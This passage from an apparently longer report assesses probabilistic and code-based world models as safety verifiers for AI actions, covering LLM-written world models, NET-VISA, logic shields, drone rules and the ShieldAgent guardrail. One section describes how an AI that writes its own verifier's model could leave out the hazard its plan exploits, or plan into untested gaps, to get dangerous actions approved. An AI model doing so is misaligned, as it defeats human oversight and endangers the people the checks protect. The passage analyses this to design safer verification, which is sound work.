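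Experts can also be wrong, especially about rare events. Roger Cooke's method asks experts some questions whose answers are already known, and gives more weight to those who do well on them. It works best for ordinary quantities, since checking whether an expert's estimate of "one in 10,000" is accurate would take tens of thousands of cases.

A modest amount of expert judgment can still prevent bad mistakes. Suppose an engineer's estimate of 0.01 carries as much weight as 100 pump-weeks of data. After a year with no failures, the combined estimate is 1/204, or about 0.005, instead of zero.

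People seem to be better at supplying rules. For UW-CSE, Richardson and Domingos asked four members of the department to describe how it worked. Without seeing the database, the four produced 96 rules, including "each student has at most one advisor". The rules contradicted each other, which limited their use as pure logic, but with learned weights they gave the best results in the study. Adding rules found by a program made the results worse. Kok and Domingos later got better results from learned rules on their easier test, so hand-written rules aren't always better. Still, the findings suggest that it is sensible to have people write most of the rules and to learn most of the numbers from data.

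### Testing a learned model at a larger site

Researchers would need years of records from many sites of different sizes to test whether data alone are enough. The records, which a water company might have, would need to include which pumps technicians serviced and why. A program would learn rules and probabilities from sites with fewer than 50 pumps. Without changing the model, researchers would then use it to predict single failures, joint failures and the effects of maintenance at sites with several hundred pumps. For comparison, engineers would write a second model using the same failure data.

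If the learned model's stated ranges contained the true rates at the larger sites, and it approved no more of the dangerous maintenance jobs than the engineers' model did, data alone would be enough for equipment of that kind. If only the engineers' model met both conditions, the rules would have to come from people or another source of knowledge about why pumps fail. The records would need to be extensive, since even a thousand pairs of pumps would have only about 50 joint failures in ten years.

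Researchers should also remove every record of one known type of accident before training. A program trained only on the remaining records could predict that accident if it results from a new combination of familiar causes. The program would have no basis for predicting a burst water main if no building in the records had had one.

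## World models written by language models

A language model's training data includes text about pumps, fuses, careless technicians and burst water mains, even if no maintenance log records a burst main. Several research groups now have language models write the world model as program code, then use tests or recorded data to correct it. They call the result a code world model.

Using a language model to write the rules avoids the worst part of older rule learning, the blind search through trillions of candidates, because the model can propose a sensible rule straight away. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends code where the rules are fixed and could be written down, as in games and software tools, and the language model itself as the predictor where events depend on open-ended knowledge. A hospital includes both cases, since its wiring follows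 fixed rules but the behavior of its patients and staff mostly doesn't.

### Propose, run, repair

The language model starts with a description of the state, a list of possible actions and some recorded transitions, each a state, an action and the state that followed. It writes a function that predicts the next state. A test program runs the function on the recorded transitions and returns any mismatches, and the language model repairs the code. If the basement's log showed both pumps stopping in the same week three times in a year, the language model might add a shared fuse to the code.

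WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, uses this loop to write one Python program that models a whole environment. WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it is poorly suited to describing a pump that fails one week in a hundred.

PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes many small programs instead and gives each a weight. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, developed this into a system called OneLife. Each of its laws has a condition, such as "there is a zombie nearby", and an effect, such as "the zombie moves one step towards the player". The probability that some quantity takes the value v combines the predictions φ of all the laws that apply:

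$$p(v) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

An optimiser fits the weights θ to the data and pushes the weights of bad laws towards zero. As in Markov logic, the effect of one law depends on which others apply. Suppose two laws each give a pump a 90% chance of working, or odds of 9 to 1. If both laws have weight 1, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, or about 99%, but if both have weight 0.5, the combined probability is still 90%.

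### Worlds with chance in them

Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on a survival game in which a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. An agent run by a language model played one episode, with no rewards and no knowledge of the game's specific rules. A language model then wrote a law for each change it found in the recording of that episode.

To score the result, the researchers put each real next state among six to ten false ones that broke a rule, for example by letting the player make a tool without the materials. OneLife ranked the real state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's way of fitting weights, 8.5% for random guessing and 0% for WorldCoder. In about four cases out of five, then, OneLife gave an impossible state a higher probability than the real one.

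It did better at comparing plans. In three tests, each with one good and one bad plan, the good plan scored higher in simulations with the learned model. In one test, making a sword before fighting actually did twice as much damage per second as fighting at once (2.0 against 1.0), while the model's estimates were 2.03 and 1.67. Those estimates are accurate enough for choosing a plan, but a verifier has to compare a risk with a fixed limit, so the risk estimate itself must be accurate.

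*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) deals with worlds that an agent can only partly observe. In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening correctly indicates which one 85% of the time. In their system, a language model starts from ten human demonstrations and writes short probabilistic programs for the starting state, the effects of actions, what the agent observes and the rewards. It then repairs any program that fails to cover the data. In simulated puzzles and grid worlds, the system matched or beat every alternative, including a language model that chose actions directly, but it needs to know the hidden states after each episode.

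A program "covers" an observation if it gives it any probability above zero. A tiger program with 60% or 99% instead of 85% would therefore get a perfect score. Curtis and colleagues tried stricter measures, but these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less useful feedback. Coverage does test whether a model allows everything that has happened, which a safety model must do. But a basement model that gave each pump a 30% chance of failing every week would also pass, whatever the true rate.

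### Code that stays exact

Where chance plays little part, the results are much stronger. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model turn the rules of a game, plus some sample play, into a Python program. A standard search algorithm using this program played better than the same language model choosing moves directly. Aguilar Martín repeated this with Connect Four in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), and the program with search won 29 of 30 games. The language model had almost certainly seen the rules of Connect Four before, so this shows that it can write down a model of a game it knows, which is easier than discovering a model.

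Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured how errors build up in three small deterministic worlds, one of them a triage queue with patients who get worse as they wait. A language model wrote each world as code from its stated rules, and the code had to run without breaking declared invariants, such as a rule that no queue has a negative length. The code then matched the true world exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted one step at a time didn't complete any run correctly. In the three runs that the researchers plotted, its first error came after 2.3 steps on average.

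A correct program avoids the errors that compound from step to step in a predictor, but the size of this advantage depends on the predictor. Schwoebel and colleagues used small language models that run on consumer hardware, and a leading model would probably stay accurate for more than two steps. The lead authors also work for the company that makes the framework they tested.

The checks behind the word "verified" show only that the code runs and respects the declared invariants, so its rules can still be wrong. When a weak language model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, but none of the programs was right in every case.

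### Machines and images

Physical mechanisms are harder to model. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models of September 2026 could write 3D simulations of machines, such as a ball that rolls down a ramp, tips a seesaw and knocks over dominoes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each working with its company's coding tool, produced code that ran at least 99% of the time. An AI judge scored how well each stage of a machine set off the next, and the two models got 5.3 and 4.1 out of 10. Scores generally fell as the chains grew from 4 stages to 13. Fable 5.1's scores fell to about a fifth of their 4-stage level, while those of GPT-6 Astra with its coding tool fell much less. Most serious accidents in a hospital would also be chains of events, so code that runs is weak evidence of a usable model.

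*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) got better results by dividing the work. Software turns camera images into a list of objects and positions. A language model then proposes six programs that differ in structure, and a numerical optimiser fits up to 12 constants in each. The system keeps the program with the smallest error on recordings not used for fitting. This division is similar to the one that worked for older systems, where the numbers also came from data but people wrote the rules.

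On four simulated control tasks, a planner using these programs succeeded 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% when it used the true simulator. These runs had access to the simulator's internal state. A version that worked from images alone reached 87.6%, slightly above the best neural network at 85.8%. The structure of the program mattered most. When earlier systems modeled a two-jointed arm, they all treated its fingertip as a free-floating point. More fitting could not correct this, because none of the programs contained the arm's geometry.

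### How much of this is probabilistic, and how big is it?

Most of these models don't use probability. WorldCoder's programs are deterministic, as are those of Schwoebel and colleagues and of Bai and Xiong. OneLife, PoE-World and the system of Curtis and colleagues produce probabilities, but the tests described above measure ranking, planning or coverage. They don't show whether an event with a stated probability of 0.01 happens 1% of the time, and the basement's limit of 0.002 depends on that kind of accuracy.

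The models are also small. Bai and Xiong allow 12 constants per program, and Curtis and colleagues look for short programs. The richest of these worlds, the survival game, has more than 100 entries in its state, but a hospital's wiring diagram alone could have thousands.

Only Curtis and colleagues tested their system outside games and simulators. They used a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, which had to find an apple in a small room and in a lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture. A person first scanned each space and drove the robot through ten demonstrations. The test used real sensors, but a wrong model would only make the search for the apple longer.

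### A perfect score and a losing model

Today's models are small but will probably grow. A more serious problem is that a program can pass every test and still be wrong in situations that matter. Aguilar Martín demonstrates this with a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. DeepMind published the game after his language model's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to have been trained on it. He added one rule, that if the game reaches 100 moves and both generals are alive, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent players, who survive much longer.

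He left this rule out of the instructions and had the language model write the game as code 20 times. To pass, a program had to predict every move correctly in about 40 random games. Nine programs passed, and in all nine cases the sample happened to include no game that the missing rule decided. All ten programs whose samples did include one failed. (The remaining program got the basic game wrong.)

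A planner using the nine passing programs scored 34.5% against the same planner using the true rules. Draws counted as half a win, so an even match would give about 50%. Other flaws in the code could have caused some of that loss, so Aguilar Martín also wrote a version by hand that lacked only the one rule. It scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, while the complete version scored 49.5%.

He sums up the danger in a formula. If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, and missing it costs a planner κ, then a test on N random games leaves an expected loss of

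$$\kappa\,(1-r)^N$$

If r, the share of games in which the rule comes up, is 2.5%, there is a 36% chance that the rule never comes up in 40 games. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand takes about 270 games. For a rule that comes up once in a million games, the same reduction takes 6.9 million games.

The same thing could happen in the basement. Suppose a language model writes the nine-line program but leaves out the line saying that a pump is out while someone services it. If technicians service a pump in 2.5% of weeks, a test on 40 random weeks has a 36% chance of including no service, in which case the program would pass with a perfect score. The verifier would then put the flood risk of any service at 0.0011 and approve it, although the true risk is 0.011.

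A hazard missing from the model is the central danger for a safety model, because an AI planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes rather than choosing at random. When a hazard is missing, the model predicts good outcomes for dangerous actions too. The better the AI is at planning, the more reliably it will find those actions, even if it has no wish to cause harm.

Bai and Xiong found the same problem by accident. Two of their programs for the two-jointed arm were nearly identical, but only the first included the limit on how far the elbow bends. Leaving it out hardly changed the measured error, because the recordings rarely reached that limit. But without it, the plans included angles that the arm couldn't reach. Removing the limit from the first program cut success to 82.8%, and adding it to the second raised success to the simulator's level.

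### Examples didn't supply the rule

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model cases in which the missing rule applies, and none worked. With 54 real examples, the programs still got 4% of the test moves wrong and still lacked the rule. With 200 games to learn from and new games at each repair, all 40 programs lacked it. He then found that his software had been cutting the error messages short, so he fixed it to show the correct result next to the wrong one. The next 12 programs also lacked the rule, though nine of them got nearly everything else right.

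When he included the rule in the instructions, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. He concludes that these models translate rules into code but don't infer them. Claude Sonnet, one of the models he tried, identified the conflicting results but wrote that its code "already matched the specification".

That conclusion may not hold for other models or other cases. Nearly all the experiments used GPT-5.4 models, and stronger ones may give more weight to conflicting data. The invented tiebreak is also harder than many real cases, since a language model could have learned from its training data that a pump stops during a service. But with any model, if the sample contains no case where a rule applies, the data fit equally well with and without the rule, so it has to come from the instructions or from prior knowledge.

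### Ways to catch a missing rule

Testers can do far better by choosing which situations to check than by relying on random play. Aguilar Martín built a second game, Beacon, to show this. Each player has a secret type and must make eight safe moves, which reveal the type to the opponent. Then each guesses the other's type. A random player usually makes a fatal move early, so only one random game in 65,536 reaches the guess. Aguilar Martín changed a correct model to reverse its conclusion about the opponent's type in the final round only. The faulty model passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played.

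Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. The planner used the true rules and not the model being tested, so the model did not affect which situations came up. The equivalent for the basement would be to test the program on 40 weeks with a service instead of 40 random weeks.

A systematic search also works in small worlds. For Beacon, it found the error after 17 positions, though only because every unsafe move ends the game and leaves little to search. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín checked a program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play, which amounts to a proof for this one game. In most worlds, the number of positions grows far too fast to check them all.

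A formal proof can cover every state without visiting each one, but someone must first state the property to be proved. For example, a verifier could prove that the basement program never counts a pump under service as running, but a person who thought of that property could have just added the missing rule.

Testers also have to check whether the model correctly predicts what can be observed, not just what happens. In a version of noughts and crosses where neither player can see the centre square, Aguilar Martín left out the rule about what is hidden. The resulting program predicted every move correctly but was right only 2% of the time about what the players could see. A hospital model could likewise predict how a patient's condition changes but be wrong about what the nurse's monitor shows.

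All of these checks compare the program with the true game, but nobody has a true program of a hospital to compare a model with. Li and colleagues note that there is no general standard of correctness even for artificial environments, because each field has its own tests. Checks on a hospital model would have to rely on records, controlled trials of equipment and staff knowledge, and there may be no records of the rarest events.

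### When the author wants to pass

So far the omissions have been accidental or made deliberately in experiments. If the AI proposing an action also writes or helps write the model, it could leave out exactly the hazard its plan involves. Aguilar Martín's formula doesn't protect against this, because it treats r as a fact about the world, whereas a dishonest author can choose an error for which r is practically zero.

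A world model needs far fewer tests for the same assurance if the tests are drawn after it is finished. If the author can't see the tests in advance, 300 random games without an error give 95% confidence that the model makes an error in less than 1% of random games. An author who has seen the tests can write a program to fit them, so Aguilar Martín's bound for that case has to allow for every program the author might have written. For a program of 10,000 bits, or roughly 30 lines of Python, the same assurance would take about 694,000 games.

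Even then, the 1% refers to random games, and an AI that knows where the gap is can go there every time. Trusted play reduces this risk because the tests then include the situations that a competent planner reaches, but a much more capable AI might use a plan that the trusted planner would never try. Checking every reachable state avoids this problem but is practical only for small worlds.

Another option is to have several AI systems write world models independently and let the verifier use the highest risk that any of the models gives. One honest and competent system would then be enough to block a dangerous action. However, this would cause more false alarms, and a single bad world model could block every action. Independent systems can also make the same mistake. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder all left out the tiebreak when they worked from the same incomplete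 rules, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the omission.

The most useful precaution may be to have engineers list the hazards and let the AI only turn the list into code. The AI then has less room to leave something out, and translation is the part of the job that language models do well. People would still have to review the code, and the list would omit any hazards the engineers didn't know about.

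### A trial with hidden hazards

Researchers could test this on a detailed simulator of a hospital's power and water systems. They would add 100 hazards, with frequencies from one week in 100 to one week in a million. Half the hazards would be described in engineering textbooks and the rest would be invented. Language models would write a probabilistic model of the site from its manuals and simulated logs, without access to the simulator's code. Other AI systems would then look for plans that are safe according to the written model but dangerous in the simulator. In a second round, the researchers would instruct the language models to hide one hazard from the systems testing their work.

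If the written models caught nearly all the textbook hazards, gave probabilities close to the true ones and led the verifier to approve almost no dangerous plans in either round, language models would have largely solved the problem of how to get world models, at least for equipment. If the written models missed only the invented hazards, language models could still do most of the writing, but engineers would have to supply the site-specific details. Failure in the second round alone would mean that the AI under test must not help write the model. A simulator can't show whether the results would also hold for hazards that no engineer has thought of, because someone had to program each of the 100 hazards in the test.

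## Systems in use, from earthquake monitoring to guardrails for AI agents

Some systems that combine logic with probability already work with real data. The most successful is NET-VISA, which helps detect nuclear explosions. Others have extracted facts from scientific papers, determined where a drone may fly, and evaluated the actions of AI agents. The safety uses have mostly been limited to simulators and benchmarks.

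### Detecting nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that pick up vibrations in rock and sound waves in the sea and air. Software at the CTBTO's data centre turns the recordings into detections, each with a time, a direction, a strength and a measure of how fast the wave crossed the station. Another program then works out which detections came from the same event, and where and when it happened. Analysts correct the program's list of events, nearly all of which are natural, and publish a bulletin.

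From 2001 the organisation used a program called Global Association for this step. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and, for each cell, looks for combinations of detections that an event there could have caused. This produces many overlapping candidates, and the settings for choosing among them are hard to tune. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth designed NET-VISA to replace Global Association, in a project that began in 2009.

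In NET-VISA, a possible world is a list of events, each with a location, depth, time and magnitude, plus an explanation for every detection. A detection may be a wave from one of the events, the reverberation that follows an earlier wave, or noise. Nobody knows in advance how many events there are, so the model has to be open-universe.

Much of the model is textbook physics. Standard tables give the time a wave should take to reach each station. Ten years of earthquake records give the probability of an event in each place, and the analysts' past bulletins show how often each station misses a wave and how far its measurements tend to be off. According to *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), the first version took a few minutes to write as a probabilistic program, but the running system may create hundreds of thousands of random variables. These come from a few relationships, repeated for every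 event, station and type of wave.

NET-VISA searches for a single world that explains the detections well, because adding up the probabilities of all possible worlds would be infeasible. It first treats each detection as the earliest wave from some event and calculates where that event would have been. It then reassigns detections to the events that explain them best. For each event it tries 100 random changes to the location, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best one. After repeating these two steps, it deletes any event that doesn't make the detections more probable than noise and reverberation would.

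This is fast enough to produce a bulletin six hours after the data arrive, the same schedule as the old program. But Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors*, describe the search as heuristic, so it may overlook a better explanation. A verifier also needs the total probability of all the worlds in which harm occurs, including individually unlikely ones, and NET-VISA's search is designed to avoid computing that sum.

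### More than half the missed events

Between July 2018 and July 2019, the list from the older program, Global Association, contained 69.8% of the events that analysts eventually published, and NET-VISA's contained 86.4%, so NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many. NET-VISA also did slightly better on false alarms. The published bulletin left out 52.5% of its events, compared with 55.9% of Global Association's. Some of the events left out were real, but too few stations had detected them.

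Analysts made the published bulletin by starting from the old program's list and then looking at NET-VISA's additions, so it isn't an independent standard. A better check used events from 2013 whose locations seismologists knew to within five kilometres from other evidence. NET-VISA found more of these than either the old program or the analysts. In another test, analysts returned to three days of data they had already finished and checked 116 more events from NET-VISA. Of these, 42 were real, although only six met the standard for publication.

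A model that bases its probabilities only on where earthquakes have happened before might miss a nuclear test in an area with few earthquakes. NET-VISA therefore gives every location some probability. In a rerun of the 2013 data, the location of North Korea's nuclear test that year contributed −12.7 to the event's score, but the total was still 821.5. The evidence from the stations easily outweighs an unusual location when the explosion is large. Location could matter more for a faint explosion that only a few stations detect, because its score would be much closer to the cutoff.

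The organisation introduced NET-VISA cautiously. From January 2018, all its analysts used the program to find extra events after they had reviewed the old list. Five years later, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing it for a larger role (*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, 2023). In 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead (CTBTO, 2026). The approved version learns its probabilities from five to ten years of data, whereas the earlier one updated them every week from the latest 60 days.

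So a model that took minutes to write was approved for this role only after 16 years, and analysts will still review its results. That record is strong evidence that an explicit probabilistic model can beat conventional software on a hard problem with global data. It is weaker evidence about safety guarantees, because NET-VISA can be useful even when it is wrong about half its events. Its developers weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one when they chose how much past data to train on. A verifier would be useless if it approved dangerous actions at anything like these error rates.

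### What became of DeepDive

DeepDive, which Christopher Ré's group developed at Stanford, used weighted rules to turn text into databases. Users wrote rules for finding possible facts in the text and judging whether they were true. For example, a rule could treat the words "and his wife" between two names as evidence that the people are married. DeepDive learned how much weight to give each rule, usually from examples that it labelled automatically by comparing the text with an existing database. It then estimated the probability of each possible fact by random sampling.

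A typical DeepDive application had a few dozen rules, but grounding them over a large collection of documents could produce hundreds of millions of variables. In palaeontology, a DeepDive system extracted fossil records from the scientific literature about as accurately as human readers. Users could also check whether its probabilities were accurate. If only 70% of the facts given a probability of 0.9 were correct, they knew to improve the rules. Few of the other systems described here have been tested this way on real data.

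In 2017, Apple bought Lattice Data, a company that grew out of DeepDive. Active development of DeepDive stopped around the same time, and the project directed users to a successor called Snorkel. People still write rules in Snorkel, but only to label training examples. Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is and combines the rules' outputs into labels. Those labels are used to train another model, usually a neural network, and the finished system no longer contains the rules.

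DeepDive failed because neural networks had become better at learning which features of a text mattered, while its users had to describe many of those features themselves. The amount of computation was not the cause. People building databases had good reason to keep the rules only as a source of training labels. A safety auditor would lose more from this change, since nobody can check a network by reading the rules that labelled its training data.

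### Shields in three simulated games

The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues keep the rules in the finished system. Suppose an AI in state s would choose action a with probability π(a | s). The shield replaces this with the probability of the action given that the outcome is safe:

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\text{safe})=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)}\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

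The denominator is the average safety of the actions the AI might take. In the earlier example of a car that probably has an obstacle ahead, accelerating was safe with probability 0.28. If the car would accelerate half the time, and its other actions are perfectly safe, the average is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.28 × 0.5 / 0.64, or about 0.22.

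The risk of a crash falls from 36% to 16%, which is still very high. The shield never compares the risk with a limit, and if all the available actions were equally dangerous, it would change nothing. The proof shows only that the shield never makes the AI less safe according to the written model, which is a much weaker guarantee than a verifier would give.

Yang and colleagues tested the shield in three simple games. In Stars, the AI collects stars on a grid while avoiding stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the AI has to keep a car off the grass. Neural networks chose the actions and estimated where the dangers were, and the researchers wrote the ProbLog rules by hand. The Pacman shield had ten rules, and the Car Racing shield had three.

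With imperfect sensors, the shielded AI broke the safety rules 51% less often during training than an AI with no shield, and 25% less often than one with a conventional yes-or-no shield. It also scored slightly higher in the games. The benefit varied a lot between games. On a scale where 1 is the most violations, the rate fell from 0.90 to 0.01 in the easier version of Stars, but only from 0.92 to 0.65 in Pacman with one ghost.

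In Car Racing, the rules describe where the grass is and which way the car turns, but not its speed, so they can't predict a skid. With these incomplete rules, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The probabilistic shield halved violations using the same rules, partly because it let the AI take some risks during training and learn from the results. Such risks are acceptable in a racing game, but not when an AI controls a hospital's oxygen supply.

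Looking further ahead made the AI safer, at a rapidly growing cost. These are the results for Pacman:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds per evaluation | Violations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not tested |

The AI trained for 600,000 steps, and looking four steps ahead once per training step would have taken 190 days. A better encoding might help, since the program here tracks every path a ghost could take. But four moves on a small grid is a very short horizon for a safety check.

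### Mission rules for drones

Rules are easier to obtain for drones than in most domains because operators already have written rules about where they may fly. ProMis, a framework from the Honda Research Institute and the Technical University of Darmstadt, expresses such rules as a probabilistic logic program and calculates how likely each location is to satisfy them. For example, a mission designer might allow drones to fly over parks but require them to stay at least 30 metres from roads everywhere else.

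Even a simple rule like this is hard to check with certainty, because maps can be wrong by several metres. *StaR Maps* (Flade, Kohaut and colleagues, 2024) attaches an estimated error to each feature on the map. It then generates many slightly different maps, measures the distance to the nearest road in each, and summarises the distances as a probability distribution. If the average distance is 35 metres and the standard deviation is 5 metres, the drone is more than 30 metres from the road with probability 0.84, assuming a normal distribution. If a more accurate map reduces the standard deviation to 2 metres, the probability rises to 0.99.

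To cover a whole city, the software measures distances only at selected points and fills in the values between them. It also treats all roads as a group instead of comparing the drone's position with each road separately. These shortcuts avoid much of the computation usually needed to represent connections between specific objects.

The result is useful for choosing a route, but it doesn't yet guarantee that a whole flight will be legal. ProMis treats locations as independent. If a route has 100 points and each is legal with probability 0.99, multiplying the probabilities gives a 37% chance that the whole route is legal. But if the only possible error is that the entire map has shifted, the points will tend to be right or wrong together, and the true figure could be close to 99%. ProMis also needs an estimate of the map's errors, and OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map that Flade and colleagues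 use as an example, doesn't state how accurate its positions are.

### ShieldAgent and written policies

ShieldAgent, a guardrail for AI agents that use websites, has far more rules than the shields or the drone software. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, used the language model GPT-4o to extract the rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and the employee handbook of the software company GitLab. Under one rule, the agent must not delete confidential data if the user has no authorisation. GPT-4o then rewrote vague rules and merged duplicates. Human experts could review the result, but the method didn't require it.

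The system groups the rules by action, so it checks a proposed deletion only against the rules relevant to deletions. Language models and other tools decide whether each relevant fact is true, for instance whether the data are confidential. A program checks each rule, and a Markov logic network combines the rules using weights learned from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. ShieldAgent accepts the action if

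$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{facts})-P(\text{no action}\mid\text{facts})\ge\epsilon$$

where ε is a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the agent wants to delete confidential data without authorisation, and only the deletion rule applies. If the rule has a weight of 2, and the two probabilities add up to 1, they are 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting. The difference is −0.76, and ShieldAgent would block the deletion at any reasonable threshold. With a weight of 0.1, the difference would be only −0.05, and a user who had set ε to −0.1 would get a "safe" verdict for an action that breaks a written rule.

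These numbers measure how well an action fits the weighted rules, not the probability that it will cause harm. Few of the rules predict an action's effects, so in this report's terms ShieldAgent is closer to a safety specification with soft constraints than to a world model.

Chen and colleagues tested it on 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent, covering six websites and 1,080 rules. Their breakdown lists half the runs as safe, although the text of the paper describes all of them as unsafe. The unsafe runs came from two kinds of attack, one on the agent's memory and the other on the web pages it visited. Averaged over both, the results were:

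| Method | Accuracy | False positives | Broken rules identified | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o directly | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Asking about every rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

Organising the rules helped, but if a false positive means a safe run that the system flagged, these figures imply that ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe runs. The attacks also targeted the web agent, not ShieldAgent, which an attacker could try to deceive about whether data are confidential. And a current language model might do much better than GPT-4o when asked directly, which could reduce the advantage of the rules.

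ShieldAgent also did better than the alternatives on three existing benchmarks, with accuracy between 87% and 94%. (The caption for one of these sets of results says that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1 points. This is too small to affect the comparison, but it is a strange thing to do to experimental results.)

In a more realistic test, ShieldAgent monitored an agent while it worked and gave it feedback. Among the GitLab tasks that the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so the agent still broke a rule in about half of them. Among completed shopping tasks, the share rose from 46.8% to 65.3%.

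### Small domains and special-purpose solvers

| System | Rules | Who wrote them | Neural part | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | One short model | Researchers | None | A score for each event |
| DeepDive | A few dozen per application | Its users | None needed | A probability for each fact |
| Logic shields | 3 for racing, 10 for Pacman | Researchers | Sensors and choice of action | Proof of no added risk within the model |
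| ProMis and StaR Maps | A short program per mission | Mission designers | Optional perception | A probability for each location |
| ShieldAgent | 1,080 in its benchmark | GPT-4o, with optional human review | Judging which facts are true | A score with a threshold |

None of these systems bounds the probability that an action will cause harm in the real world. NET-VISA and DeepDive work out what has already happened or what a document says. The drone software checks locations against rules, and ShieldAgent does the same for actions. Only the shields predict the consequences of an action, and they do so for at most three steps in a game. (Fault trees for nuclear power stations come closer to what a verifier needs, but they belong to an older engineering tradition.)

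The number of rules is also a poor measure of success. NET-VISA has by far the best record in operation, with a model that Russell could describe as a few minutes' work. This was possible because seismologists already knew how waves travel and had decades of data. ShieldAgent has over a thousand rules but no comparable knowledge of what follows from an action. A written policy records what its authors want, which is easier to obtain than knowledge of what actions cause but can't replace it.

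Nearly every system also needed its own inference method. NET-VISA's search relies on working backwards from a wave to its source, and StaR Maps relies on filling in values between nearby points. Neither technique would help with a hospital's drug interactions. Russell presents general-purpose inference as a main attraction of probabilistic programming, since in principle nobody has to design an algorithm for each new domain. But if every new domain needs years of work by inference specialists, explicit models could succeed many times without becoming a general method for AI safety.

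### A deployment that would be evidence of scaling

Hospitals already require permits for work on their power, water and oxygen supplies. A good deployment would use an explicit model to check these permits at several hospitals, first alongside the existing process and later with the authority to refuse a job. NET-VISA ran alongside the old program for more than seven years before the working group approved the change, and hospitals would have good reason to wait at least as long before giving the model that authority.

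The hospitals would record every dangerous job the model approved, every safe job it blocked, and the hours staff spent updating it. They would also need to record near misses, because serious accidents are too rare to judge the model by. If the model caught more dangerous jobs than the existing process without blocking many more safe ones, that would show that explicit models can work as verifiers in at least one real domain.

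Evidence of wider scaling would require engineers in a second domain with different physics, such as a chemical plant or a railway, to use the same modelling language and solver without help from their inventors. The approach would be starting to scale if those engineers could build a working model in months. If they had to design a new inference algorithm first, the hospital system would be, like NET-VISA, an impressive solution to only one problem.

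## Whether people can audit such a model

Before a hospital lets a model refuse maintenance jobs, its engineers will want to check the model themselves. Supporters of explicit models consider auditability the main advantage of these models over neural networks. An auditor has to understand each rule, predict what all the rules together imply, and notice what is missing. In the basement program, anyone who knows the notation can understand "a pump is out if someone is servicing it" in seconds. Working out that servicing a pump makes a flood ten times more likely takes some arithmetic, and nothing in the program's nine lines would remind a reader that it leaves out burst water mains.

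Understanding single statements seems to be the easy part of auditing such a model. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an earlier study in which students in a class on formal specification correctly interpreted symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

### Would this robot always win?

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position for a simple game of capture the flag, along with logical rules that limited how a team of robots could move. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer yes, or answer no for one of two reasons: some permitted plans lose, or no plan can obey the rules.

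Participants were right 45% of the time, when choosing at random would give 33%. They also leaned towards approval. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Translating the formulas into English did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

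In a safety check, a bias towards approval is more dangerous than a bias towards rejection. With this bias, a majority vote among several reviewers could also make the check less reliable, since most of them may miss the same flaw. It would be better to reject the model if any reviewer can produce one losing plan, because a computer can easily confirm that the plan obeys the rules and loses.

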